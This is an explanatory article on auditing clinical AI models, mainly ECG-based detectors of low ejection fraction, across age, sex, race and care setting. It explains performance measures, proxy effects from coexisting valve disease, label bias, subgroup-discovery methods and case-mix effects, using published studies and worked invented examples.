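# Auditing Clinical AI by Age, Sex, Race and Care Setting, and Testing Whether It Detects the Disease or a Coexisting One

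## What does an overall accuracy figure hide?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Older models are mostly regression equations. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that uses clinical and laboratory measurements to predict whether a patient having surgery for bowel cancer will need a permanent stoma. Newer models are often neural networks, which find their own patterns in raw data such as scans or heart recordings. Both kinds output a number between 0 and 1, called the patient's score.

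To act on a model's scores, a hospital also needs an alert threshold, the score at or above which staff take action, such as ordering a scan, calling a doctor or operating. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, that means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Clinicians from different countries, asked about the same model, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

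### The usual measures, on ten patients

The ten patients below are invented. A model has scored each one for low ejection fraction, a condition in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out too small a share of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan is the reference standard, meaning its result is treated as the truth about who has the condition. The alert threshold is 0.5.

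| Patient | Score | Alert | Low ejection fraction | Valve disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 0.65 | yes | no | yes |
| E | 0.55 | yes | yes | yes |
| F | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| G | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| H | 0.08 | no | yes | no |
| I | 0.05 | no | no | no |
| J | 0.02 | no | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Here it flags three of the four (A, C and E), so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here four out of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here three out of five, or 60%.

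Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5% of patients have low ejection fraction, only about 11% of its alerts would be right.

All of these figures change when the threshold moves, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. Across all possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, it is the fraction in which the patient with the disease has the higher score. The table gives 24 such pairs, and 17 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

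In the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A common way to approximate the AUPRC is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each patient with the disease, and average the results. Here the values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8, which average 0.69. Guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.40 in this table, so 0.69 is middling here but would be excellent for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. Machine-learning papers report both the AUPRC and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on the AUPRC, partly because it doesn't directly count the healthy patients whom a model correctly leaves alone. They criticize the F1 score more strongly, because it was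 the only one of the 32 measures they examined that failed both of their criteria. These were that the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of mistakes.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The ten scores average 0.40 and four in ten patients have the disease, so the model is calibrated on average. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no patient would trigger an alert.

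The last column shows that every alert went to a patient with valve disease. Among those five patients, the model ranks low ejection fraction no better than chance (three pairs right out of six), and the same is true among the other five (two out of four). The average calibration also fails within each group. Patients with valve disease have an average score of 0.72, but 60% of them have low ejection fraction. The rest have an average score of 0.08, but 20% of them have it. A model that detects only valve disease could produce this table, and its overall AUROC would still be 0.71.

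### Does it work for everyone, and what is it responding to?

An overall accuracy figure can therefore hide two problems. The model may work for some groups of patients and fail for others. It may also be responding to something other than the disease it is meant to detect.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems that an overall accuracy figure can hide. The first is hidden stratification, in which a model performs worse in a subset of patients but the drop may not show in aggregate test results. The second is reliance on the wrong feature. For example, a skin cancer model might learn to recognise the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles instead of the moles themselves. It would give correct answers for as long as surgeons kept marking the dangerous moles. Liu and colleagues would count even those correct answers as errors, because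 a model that reaches the right output by a flawed route is at high risk of producing wrong outputs later.

Ink is easy to rule out once somebody thinks of it. A coexisting condition, meaning another disease that some patients have alongside the target, is harder, because it is real illness and leaves real traces in the data. When a model appears to detect its target because it detects such a companion, the result is a proxy effect, and this is where the two problems meet. Patient H has low ejection fraction and nothing else, so a model that relies on valve disease misses H, and it will miss most people like H. They are a group the model fails, though not one that a breakdown by age or sex would name. If people with the target disease alone are more common among, say, younger patients or in outpatient clinics, the proxy effect will also appear there as a gap in sensitivity, and an auditor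 who looks only at age or care setting may blame the wrong cause. (Later sections take up the methods for separating the two signals.)

### The cheap test and the scarce one

The main example below is AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 leads, or views of the heart, and lasts ten seconds. It is cheap, and hospitals do it routinely, often for patients whose complaint has nothing to do with the heart's structure. Doctors use it mainly to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks.

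An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that shows the heart's valves, walls and chambers in motion. It is the usual way to confirm structural heart disease, which includes faulty valves, thickened heart muscle and weak pumping. It needs a trained operator, and a cardiologist to interpret the images. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, cite a Canadian study in which only 48.1% of patients in hospital for heart failure had access to an echocardiogram on site.

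Neural networks trained on large numbers of ECGs paired with echocardiograms can detect structural heart disease from an ECG, at least well enough to help decide who should have an echocardiogram. Medical schools long taught that this was impossible. The best-known system is EchoNext, from Columbia University and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian. Its lead developer, Pierre Elias, says in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* that it "uses the cheaper test to figure out who needs the more expensive ultrasound".

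The developers ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling the patients' doctors. It flagged about 9% of them as high risk. Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had a scan anyway, and nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease. Nobody knows the rate among the other 45%, but it may well be lower, because their doctors had seen no reason to order a scan.

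Abbaoui and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a different ECG model, aimed at low ejection fraction, in 22,641 patients. Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the AI group received a new diagnosis, against 1.6% under usual care. Trials of this kind have not yet shown that patients live longer or stay healthier as a result.

These tools are now in ordinary use. The US device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared EchoNext in a letter dated June 8, 2026. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes it as a tool for early detection and triage, with diagnosis left to an echocardiogram. A false alarm is discovered when the echocardiogram comes back normal, but a patient the model misses may never get one, in which case the error goes unnoticed.

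### The public dataset and the 2026 study

Most models of this kind come from private hospital records that outsiders cannot check. Columbia's group has released part of its data, also under the name EchoNext, which makes independent audits possible. Elias and Finer (2026), in *EchoNext*, describe 100,000 ECGs recorded between 2008 and 2022, each with labels from an echocardiogram. A patient counts as having structural heart disease if the scan shows at least one of these:

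- an ejection fraction of 45% or less
- a left ventricular wall at least 13 mm thick
- moderate or worse disease of a heart valve
- moderate or worse weakness of the right ventricle
- raised pressure in the arteries of the lungs
- a moderate or large collection of fluid around the heart.

The dataset stores each finding separately, so a researcher can tell a patient with low ejection fraction alone from one who also has a leaking valve. It has included race and care setting only since an update in September 2025. Elias and Finer acknowledge that the records come from a single institution, that 3.4% of the patients are Asian, and that everyone in the data had both tests within a year of each other. These patients had a reason to be sent for a heart scan, and they are sicker than the general public.

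Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, used this dataset to build and test a model for low ejection fraction, with the same 45% cut-off. A neural network first reads the ECG and gives a probability for each of 71 conventional ECG findings, such as "normal ECG" or a particular kind of conduction block. A second, simpler program made of many small decision trees then combines these probabilities into one risk score. The intermediate step lets a cardiologist see which familiar findings drove a given score. For comparison, they ran the baseline model that Columbia had released with the data, which makes its prediction directly from the waveform, age, sex and five standard ECG measurements.

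Zhou and colleagues trained their model on 72,475 recordings from 26,218 patients. The internal test set holds 5,442 recordings from the same institution, one per patient, and 962 of those patients (17.7%) had low ejection fraction. The external test set holds 16,017 recordings, also one per patient, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the Boston set, 73.0% of patients are White and 57.3% of recordings come from emergency admissions, compared with 28.8% and 36.2% in the internal test set. The reference standard also differs. In Boston, a language model extracted the ejection fraction from written discharge notes, and the researchers kept only the recordings for which a second, existing set of labels agreed.

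| Test set | Low ejection fraction | AUROC, new model | AUROC, baseline | AUPRC, new model | AUPRC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (5,442) | 17.7% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 69.2% | 59.9% |
| External (16,017) | 15.7% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 57.6% | 45.8% |

The internal result looks solid. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC do not overlap (0.871 to 0.895 for the new model, 0.839 to 0.865 for the baseline). *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same baseline AUROC, 0.852, from running the baseline on the same patients.

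The six-point gap in Boston warrants more caution. The records there lacked the atrial rate, one of the baseline's inputs, so Zhou and colleagues substituted the ventricular rate. Otabor and colleagues tested the same baseline on 45,878 patients from the same hospital, took their labels from echocardiogram measurements, handled the missing input as the model's developers specify, and found an AUROC of 0.835. The two groups of patients are not identical, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but some of the gap probably comes from how Zhou and colleagues set up the test.

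Otabor and colleagues also checked calibration, which Zhou and colleagues did not report. The baseline ranks patients well, but on the internal test set its average predicted risk of low ejection fraction was 35%, twice the true rate of 17.7%. The new model may be better calibrated, but AUROC, AUPRC and F1 cannot show whether it is. Zhou and colleagues also used F1 to set their alert threshold, choosing the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on a separate validation set. Van Calster and colleagues warn against this kind of statistical choice, since it ignores the consequences of a missed patient or a wasted scan.

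Zhou and colleagues break down their overall results by age band, sex, race or ethnicity, and care setting in both test sets. In the internal set of 5,442 New York patients, they also compare patients with and without other structural heart disease, meaning any item on the dataset's list apart from ejection fraction, and with and without valve disease specifically. Performance was similar whether or not patients had these conditions, so they infer that the model responds to low ejection fraction itself and not merely to the conditions that accompany it. They did not make these comparisons in the Boston data, so the inference is based on the New York patients alone.

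## How is a subgroup audit designed?

A subgroup audit is a planned comparison of a model's performance across patient groups, such as those defined by age or care setting. Planning matters because many ordinary choices, such as where to divide age bands, can make a gap between groups appear or vanish.

Liu and colleagues set out a full procedure, the medical algorithmic audit, which they adapted from a framework for AI products in general. It has five stages:

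1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the model is for and what harm it could do.
2. Mapping: they trace the patient's path through the hospital and list the places where an error could arise.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the model's documentation, suitable test data and the results of earlier evaluations.
4. Testing: they compare subgroups, read through individual errors, and try inputs chosen to make the model fail.
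5. Reflection: they decide what to change and write a report.

Hospital staff can do most of a subgroup audit without the developer's code. Liu and colleagues say that sending the model new cases and recording its outputs gives most of the benefit of full access. They consider the training data a low priority, because a neural network can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly on new patients.

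No audit can test everything, so auditors rank the risks during the mapping stage. Auditors of a system that detects hip fractures scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The combined score is only for deciding which risks to test first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any score as a safety cut-off.

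### The decision and the groups

The decision that a model informs determines which mistakes matter most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare several hospital models on this point. A sepsis alert brings staff to the bedside of a patient who may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. Delay can kill, so they would compare groups on the share of cases missed, at a fixed rate of alarms. In intensive care, doctors use a predicted risk of death when they talk to families about the goals of treatment. There the number itself has to be right, so they would compare calibration. For an ECG model that selects patients for an echocardiogram, sensitivity at the alert threshold is a natural first comparison, since missed patients tend to go unnoticed. (The next section takes up the choice of measure.)

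The auditor then chooses the groups and gives a reason for each. Age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses are the usual start, because most studies record them and doctors know that they affect disease and treatment. Other groups come from knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays show a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for X-rays with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain still need a diagnosis, so the lower figure matters more. Hospital databases rarely label such groups, so someone has to review and label the images.

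Age is continuous, so the results of an audit depend on how the auditor divides it into bands. Suppose a hypothetical model detects low ejection fraction in 80% of the patients under 65 who have it and in 160 of the 200 aged 65 or over, which is also 80%. The audit finds no gap. But if the auditor splits the older band at 80, the model detects 132 of the 150 cases in patients aged 65 to 79 (88%) and only 28 of the 50 in older patients (56%). Narrower bands reveal more of these gaps, but each band contains fewer patients. An auditor who tries several sets of bands and keeps the most favorable one can make a poor model look fair, so the audit plan should specify the bands in advance.

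Auditors often merge small racial groups into "other" because each is too small to test alone, but the merged figure may describe none of them. A model could do well for Asian patients and badly for Native American patients, and the average would look ordinary. "Unknown" means that race was not recorded, perhaps because the patient declined to answer or arrived unconscious by ambulance. Merging "unknown" into "other" can therefore confuse race with care setting, and dropping patients of unknown race may remove some of the sickest people from the test. Reporting the two categories separately, with the number of patients in each, is safer.

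Separate breakdowns by age, sex and race can also hide a failure in a combination of these characteristics. A model might miss the disease in many young Black women but do better than average for young White women, young Black men and older Black women, so all three breakdowns could look even. But an audit that tests each combination directly soon runs short of patients. Four age bands, two sexes and five racial categories make 40 combinations. The New York test set that Zhou and colleagues used has 962 patients with low ejection fraction, an average of 24 per combination, and the younger groups will have fewer because the condition is rarer in young people.

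### Where the labels come from

A patient's race in a database may come from the patient's own answer, a clerk's guess or a code in an old insurance file, and these sources can disagree about the same person. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) used three American datasets, which took race from hospital records, a national health survey and a Medicare administrative code, respectively.

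Random mistakes in these records tend to make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another of the same size, but a fifth of the patients recorded in each group belong to the other. The audit will report 76% and 64%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. Mistakes that are not random can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Self-reported race is usually the better record, but an audit needs a rule for classifying people who give more than one answer. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, classified any patient who identified as Black as Black, regardless of their other answers. A patient who was both Black and Hispanic therefore counted only as Black, and they acknowledge that this prevented them from studying such combinations.

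An auditor needs to know which subgroups patients belong to, even if the model doesn't use that information. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An kept race out of their model's inputs but used it in the audit to check whether the model worked equally well across racial groups.

### When the reference standard is biased

If the reference standard is wrong more often in one group than in another, an audit can pass a biased model. Suppose two groups each include 100 patients who have a disease. Doctors have recorded it in 90 patients in the first group but only 60 in the second, perhaps because people in the second group see a doctor less often. A model trained on these records learns to find recorded disease, and it flags 81 of the 90 and 54 of the 60. An auditor who uses the same records as the reference standard finds a sensitivity of 90% in both groups and passes the model. If the model flags none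 of the unrecorded cases, its true sensitivity is 81% in the first group and 54% in the second.

Even a measuring device can cause this problem. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the device missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. An auditor who used oximeter readings as the truth would count many of the patients it missed as healthy.

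In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in medical AI. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find the patients with the greatest health needs for programmes that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. But the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because its developers assumed that sicker people cost more.

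Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013 to 2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

| Average per patient per year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
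| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. Healthcare Dive reported that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. The table shows that their average cost was higher overall, so the $1,801 figure makes sense only as a comparison between equally ill patients.

The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

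An audit that used cost as its reference standard could easily have passed this algorithm. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that Black patients' recorded costs were similar to those of healthier White patients. A score that predicted cost correctly would therefore rank the two alike. The bias became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with a direct measure of illness. According to NIHCM, changing the model to predict the number of chronic illnesses as well as cost reduced the bias by 84%.

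An echocardiogram is a much better reference standard than a bill, but audits of ECG models don't always use the scan itself. The Boston labels of Zhou and colleagues, for example, came from discharge notes. If doctors there wrote fuller notes for some groups than for others, the labels would be more reliable for those groups. (Who gets an echocardiogram in the first place is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

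### One record per patient, and a plan on file

Hospital databases store visits, and one patient may have many. The main test set of Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An held 20,203 hospital stays by 14,304 patients. They split their data by patient, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model can do well partly by recognising patients from its training data.

Dividing the data this way still lets patients who visit often count several times in the test. They are often sicker than other patients, and a few of them can make a small group look larger than it is. Keeping one record per patient, as Zhou and colleagues did, solves this. The plan should also specify which record to keep. A patient's first ECG may come from a clinic and the latest from intensive care, so the choice can change that patient's care-setting group.

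The plan then names the main measure, the alert threshold and a margin, meaning the largest gap that the hospital will accept. For example, a hospital might require that sensitivity in every group be no more than five percentage points below the overall figure. (How many patients such a test needs is a matter for the next section.)

The results of Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An show why auditors have to choose the fairness measure before they see the results. They tried to make a model that predicts hospital readmission fairer, partly by giving under-represented racial groups more weight in training. The largest difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged improved, falling from 0.206 to 0.124. But the ratio of the lowest sensitivity in any racial group to the highest, where 1 means equality, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291, although the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.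 An author who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either success or failure. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An had named the difference in flagging rates as their main test of fairness, and they reported both measures.

Roy and colleagues do not claim their largest gaps as findings because their audit plan was incomplete. These gaps were between combinations of characteristics, such as race with type of insurance. They had planned significance tests only for single characteristics and had set no minimum size for the combined groups, the smallest of which had 30 patients.

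### Searching for groups that nobody listed

An auditor can test only the groups that somebody has thought of. The simplest way to find others is to read through the model's mistakes. When auditors did this for the hip fracture system, they noticed that the errors repeatedly involved abnormal bones and joints. They then labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall.

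Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, automate the search. Their method needs each patient's predicted risk, the actual outcome and a list of characteristics, which can include ones that the model never used. In its main version it looks for groups in which the model is badly calibrated. If the outcome is death, it works like this:

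1. The program takes one characteristic, such as age, and lines up the patients from youngest to oldest. Moving along the line, it keeps two running totals: the share of all deaths so far, and the share of all predicted risk so far. If patients under 60 account for 16% of the deaths but only 10% of the predicted risk, the totals are 6 points apart at age 60. The program notes the widest gap anywhere along the line.
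2. It checks whether chance could explain that gap. It keeps each patient's outcome and prediction together as a pair, deals the pairs out at random among the patients, and measures the widest gap again. It does this 500 times. If few of the shuffled gaps are as wide as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. It repeats both steps for every other characteristic and picks the one with the strongest evidence. If none is statistically significant, after a correction for the number of characteristics tested, it stops.
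4. It tries each possible cut-point on the chosen characteristic and splits the patients at the best one.
5. It starts again within each of the two halves, and continues for up to five levels of splits.

The result is a tree in which each final branch defines a group, such as "women over 70 with low blood pressure". The method detects miscalibration that differs between patients. A model that overstates everybody's risk by the same proportion produces no split, because the running totals are shares.

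Treatment can make an accurate model look wrong. If a high score leads doctors to treat a group and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die than the model predicted, even if it was right about their risk without treatment. Neher and Wolfson deal with this by estimating what would have happened to each patient under a single reference treatment. The estimate is most trustworthy in a randomised trial. In ordinary hospital records, it can be wrong if doctors based treatment decisions on something that nobody recorded.

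They tested the method on 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments from the early 1990s, with death within 30 days as the outcome. They used 20% of the patients to build six risk models and 60% to search for groups, and held back the remaining 20%. The six models performed similarly overall, with AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.82 and generally good calibration, but the search still found large groups whose risk they misestimated. One of the more detailed models underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose symptoms took longer to ease. It overestimated the risk for 5,993 American patients without severe heart failure or damage to the front wall of the heart. Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time could have missed them.

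A search through so many combinations can easily turn up flukes, so Neher and Wolfson held back some patients. They sorted these patients into groups by the same rules and measured each group's miscalibration again. The new figures correlated strongly with the old ones, and the agreement was more stable when they left out groups of fewer than 50 patients.

Simulations gave a rough idea of what the method can miss. When there was no real gap, it split the patients in 4.8% of runs with 1,000 patients, close to the 5% its significance level allows. When the miscalibration was large, it made at least one split in 94% of runs. When the miscalibration was small, it identified the responsible characteristics in only 6% of runs, so a tree with no splits is weak evidence that a model is equally well calibrated for everyone. The significance test applies to each split, not to the finished tree, and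 Neher and Wolfson describe the estimates for the final groups as exploratory.

Testing planned groups gives people who have historically received worse care a result of their own, even when the gap turns out to be small. A search can find combinations nobody would have listed, though some may mean little to a doctor, and it can use only characteristics the database records. A sensible audit tests the planned groups first and then searches. Anything the search finds should become a planned group in a new set of patients. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming results for the original planned groups in new patients too, because the groups are small and an auditor who tests many of them will find some gaps by chance.

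A search could also help show whether a model relies on a coexisting disease. With the public EchoNext data, an auditor could include valve disease among the characteristics searched. If a model relied on valve disease, the search should show that the model underestimates risk in patients without it, as in the ten-patient table in the previous section.

### Which parts of an audit break?

Roy and colleagues tested the audit methods on simulated patients. They simulated 16 diseases with 12,000 patients each, in three random versions, for a total of 48 runs. They planted known biases in the data to check whether each part of the audit gave the right answer. Because the patients are artificial, the results don't show how common bias is in real hospitals.

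| Part of the audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Testing for gaps on 15 characteristics | For 12 of the 15, the smallest group was too small to detect reliably a gap of the size observed |
| Diagnosing the cause, with the right inputs and at most one cause | Correct in 144 of 144 cases |
| Diagnosing the cause, with the wrong inputs | Correct in 0 of 48 runs |
| Recalibrating each group | Narrowed the gap in error rates in 19 of 48 runs |
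| Setting a separate alert threshold for each group | Narrowed the gap in 48 of 48 runs |
| Watching for a new gap after deployment | Detected 40 of 48 planted changes, with 27 false alarms |

To use this tool, the auditor names the inputs that might be standing in for social disadvantage. The program replaces their values with those of a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. Roy and colleagues gave it unrelated inputs in 48 runs, all with a biased model. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and identified faulty labels as the cause in the other 12. This failure is the most worrying result because nothing in the output revealed it. A test for coexisting disease has the same weakness, since an auditor who checks for valve disease may learn nothing about a different coexisting condition. The tool also gives only one answer, so when Roy and colleagues planted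 both a biased model and faulty labels, it identified only one of them in every run.

Recalibration adjusts the scores so that predicted risks match observed rates within each group. It improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs but widened the gap in error rates between groups in 28. Many of those 28 runs would have looked successful if only calibration had been reported. Using a separate threshold for each group worked much better on error rates, but it requires staff to know each patient's group when they use the model, which raises legal questions (covered in a later section).

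The monitoring tool adds up how far the gap between groups has risen above its normal level and sounds an alarm when the total passes a limit. Roy and colleagues tried three settings. At the middle one, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random versions of the population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore perform quite differently at another hospital.

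### What goes into the report

Fuller reporting is an easy partial remedy for two of these failures. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting, with each result, the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group and the smallest gap the test could have detected. In their data, the gap between age bands averaged 0.113 and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. Without knowing that limit, a reader might conclude that the model worked equally well at every age. If an audit also diagnoses the cause, the report should list the inputs the auditor examined and the reasons for choosing them.

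The main guideline for published studies is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) drew it up in *TRIPOD+AI statement* to replace a 2015 version, with the help of two surveys of researchers, doctors and other experts. Several items concern groups of patients.

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups |
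| 7 | Whether they prepared and checked the data in a similar way for each group |
| 8a | Whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across groups |
| 8b, 9c | The qualifications and demographics of anyone who made subjective judgements about outcomes or inputs |
| 12f | Any recalibration for particular groups or settings |
| 14 | Any methods they used to make the model fairer, and why |
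| 20b | Differences in patient characteristics across key demographic groups |
| 23a | Performance, with confidence intervals, for key subgroups |
| 25 | An interpretation of the results that covers fairness |

Item 8a comes closest to the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, but it would not quite have caught it, because a hospital can add up costs the same way for Black and White patients and still get a poor measure of illness. Under the same item, authors also explain why they chose the outcome, which gives a reviewer a reason to question the use of cost. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Authors decide which subgroups are "key" and do not have to state the smallest gap that their study could have detected.

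## When does a difference between groups mean something?

In the New York test set, Zhou and colleagues' model performs better for women on one common measure and for men on two others.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,731 | 2,711 |
| Low ejection fraction | 12.4% | 23.0% |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 89.9% (88.0–91.7) | 86.9% (85.1–88.5) |
| AUPRC (95% interval) | 63.4% (58.2–68.3) | 72.9% (69.1–76.1) |
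| F1 score (95% interval) | 60.4% (56.0–64.5) | 67.0% (64.0–69.7) |

Columbia's baseline model shows the same reversal. It scores higher for women on AUROC (86.9% against 83.1%) and higher for men on AUPRC (64.0% against 52.3%). The two models work quite differently, so the reversal probably comes from the patients and the measures.

Prevalence is the obvious suspect. A model that guessed would have an AUPRC of 0.124 for women and 0.230 for men. A simple adjustment puts guessing at 0 and a perfect model at 1:

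(AUPRC − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

This gives about 0.58 for women and 0.65 for men, so men's lead narrows from 9.5 points to less than 7.

The adjustment corrects only the starting point. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in both sexes. Its precision is 63% at the women's prevalence and 78% at the men's. The adjustment turns these into 0.58 and 0.72, even though the model's error rates are the same in both sexes. The difference in prevalence alone could therefore explain all of the remaining gap.

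A better comparison gives both groups the same prevalence. If each woman without the disease counts as 0.47 of a patient, women with low ejection fraction make up 23% of the weighted group, and the auditor can recalculate the AUPRC. Zhou and colleagues don't report this figure, but anyone can calculate it for the baseline model because the data and the model are public.

In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) advise against comparing groups by AUPRC, partly because it favours groups with higher prevalence. The men's higher figure does mean that an alert about a man is more likely to be right, but it isn't evidence that the model reads men's ECGs better.

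### Case mix

AUROC depends on case mix, which is the mix of severity, age and other illness in a group, though it doesn't depend directly on prevalence. Patients who are much alike are harder to rank than patients who differ greatly.

Even a model that gives every patient the correct risk can have different AUROCs in different groups. For example, in one group, half the patients might have a 5% risk of a disease and half a 45% risk. In another, half might have a 20% risk and half a 30% risk. Prevalence is 25% in both, but the model's AUROC would be 0.77 in the first group, where risks vary more, and 0.57 in the second. No change to the model could close that gap without new information about the patients.

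*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that looks like case mix. Its system, PRISM, combines laboratory results, ECGs and data on similar past patients to answer 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether a patient will need intensive care. PRISM's AUROC falls from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.868 in those aged 85 and over, while the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" rises from 27% to 60%. Across the sex, age and ethnic groups, the correlation between that share and AUROC is −0.78.

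Among very old emergency patients, those who don't die or go to intensive care are often seriously ill too, so they resemble those who do. That would produce the correlation, but the evidence for it is thin:

- The figure leaves out Hispanic patients, who had the lowest AUROC (0.822) despite a fairly low share of "yes" outcomes. With them included, the published numbers give a correlation of only about −0.32.
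- The remaining 11 groups overlap, since each patient belongs to one sex, one age band and one ethnic group.
- For each question, Shafiq and colleagues tested all the patients with a "yes" outcome and a similar number without, so the shares are not natural prevalences.

They describe the pattern as consistent with case mix and don't claim that case mix causes it.

Comparing several models on the same patients can help show whether a difference between groups comes from the modelling method or from the data. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant. Their eight main models ranged from a published points score to neural networks. In all eight, AUROC was lower for Black recipients than for White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069, and lower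 for Hispanic recipients than for White recipients, by 0.005 to 0.053. They argue that such a consistent gap comes from the predictors and the cohort, not from any one modelling method. Possible sources include case mix and the registry's lack of information that matters more for some patients than for others.

An auditor can estimate how much of the AUROC gap between groups is explained by case mix. The auditor treats the model's predicted risks as true, simulates who gets the disease, and calculates the AUROC each group would then have. If the simulated gap is as large as the real one, the spread of risk in the groups is enough to explain it. This works only if the model is well calibrated in each group, so the auditor has to check calibration first.

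Even when case mix explains a gap, the affected patients still get less accurate predictions. A hospital may reasonably decide that a score is too inaccurate to use in patients over 85, whatever the reason.

### Ranking within a group and across groups

The usual subgroup AUROC measures how well a model ranks women against other women, or Black patients against other Black patients. Hospitals generally apply one threshold to everybody, so a model can rank patients perfectly within each group and still miss many cases or raise many false alarms in one of them.

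| Patient | Group | Has the disease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | yes | 0.40 |
| L | 1 | no | 0.20 |
| M | 2 | yes | 0.15 |
| N | 2 | no | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the AUROC is 1 within each group. But M, who is ill, scores lower than L, who is healthy, so any single threshold low enough to catch M also flags L. A threshold of 0.18 flags L and misses M.

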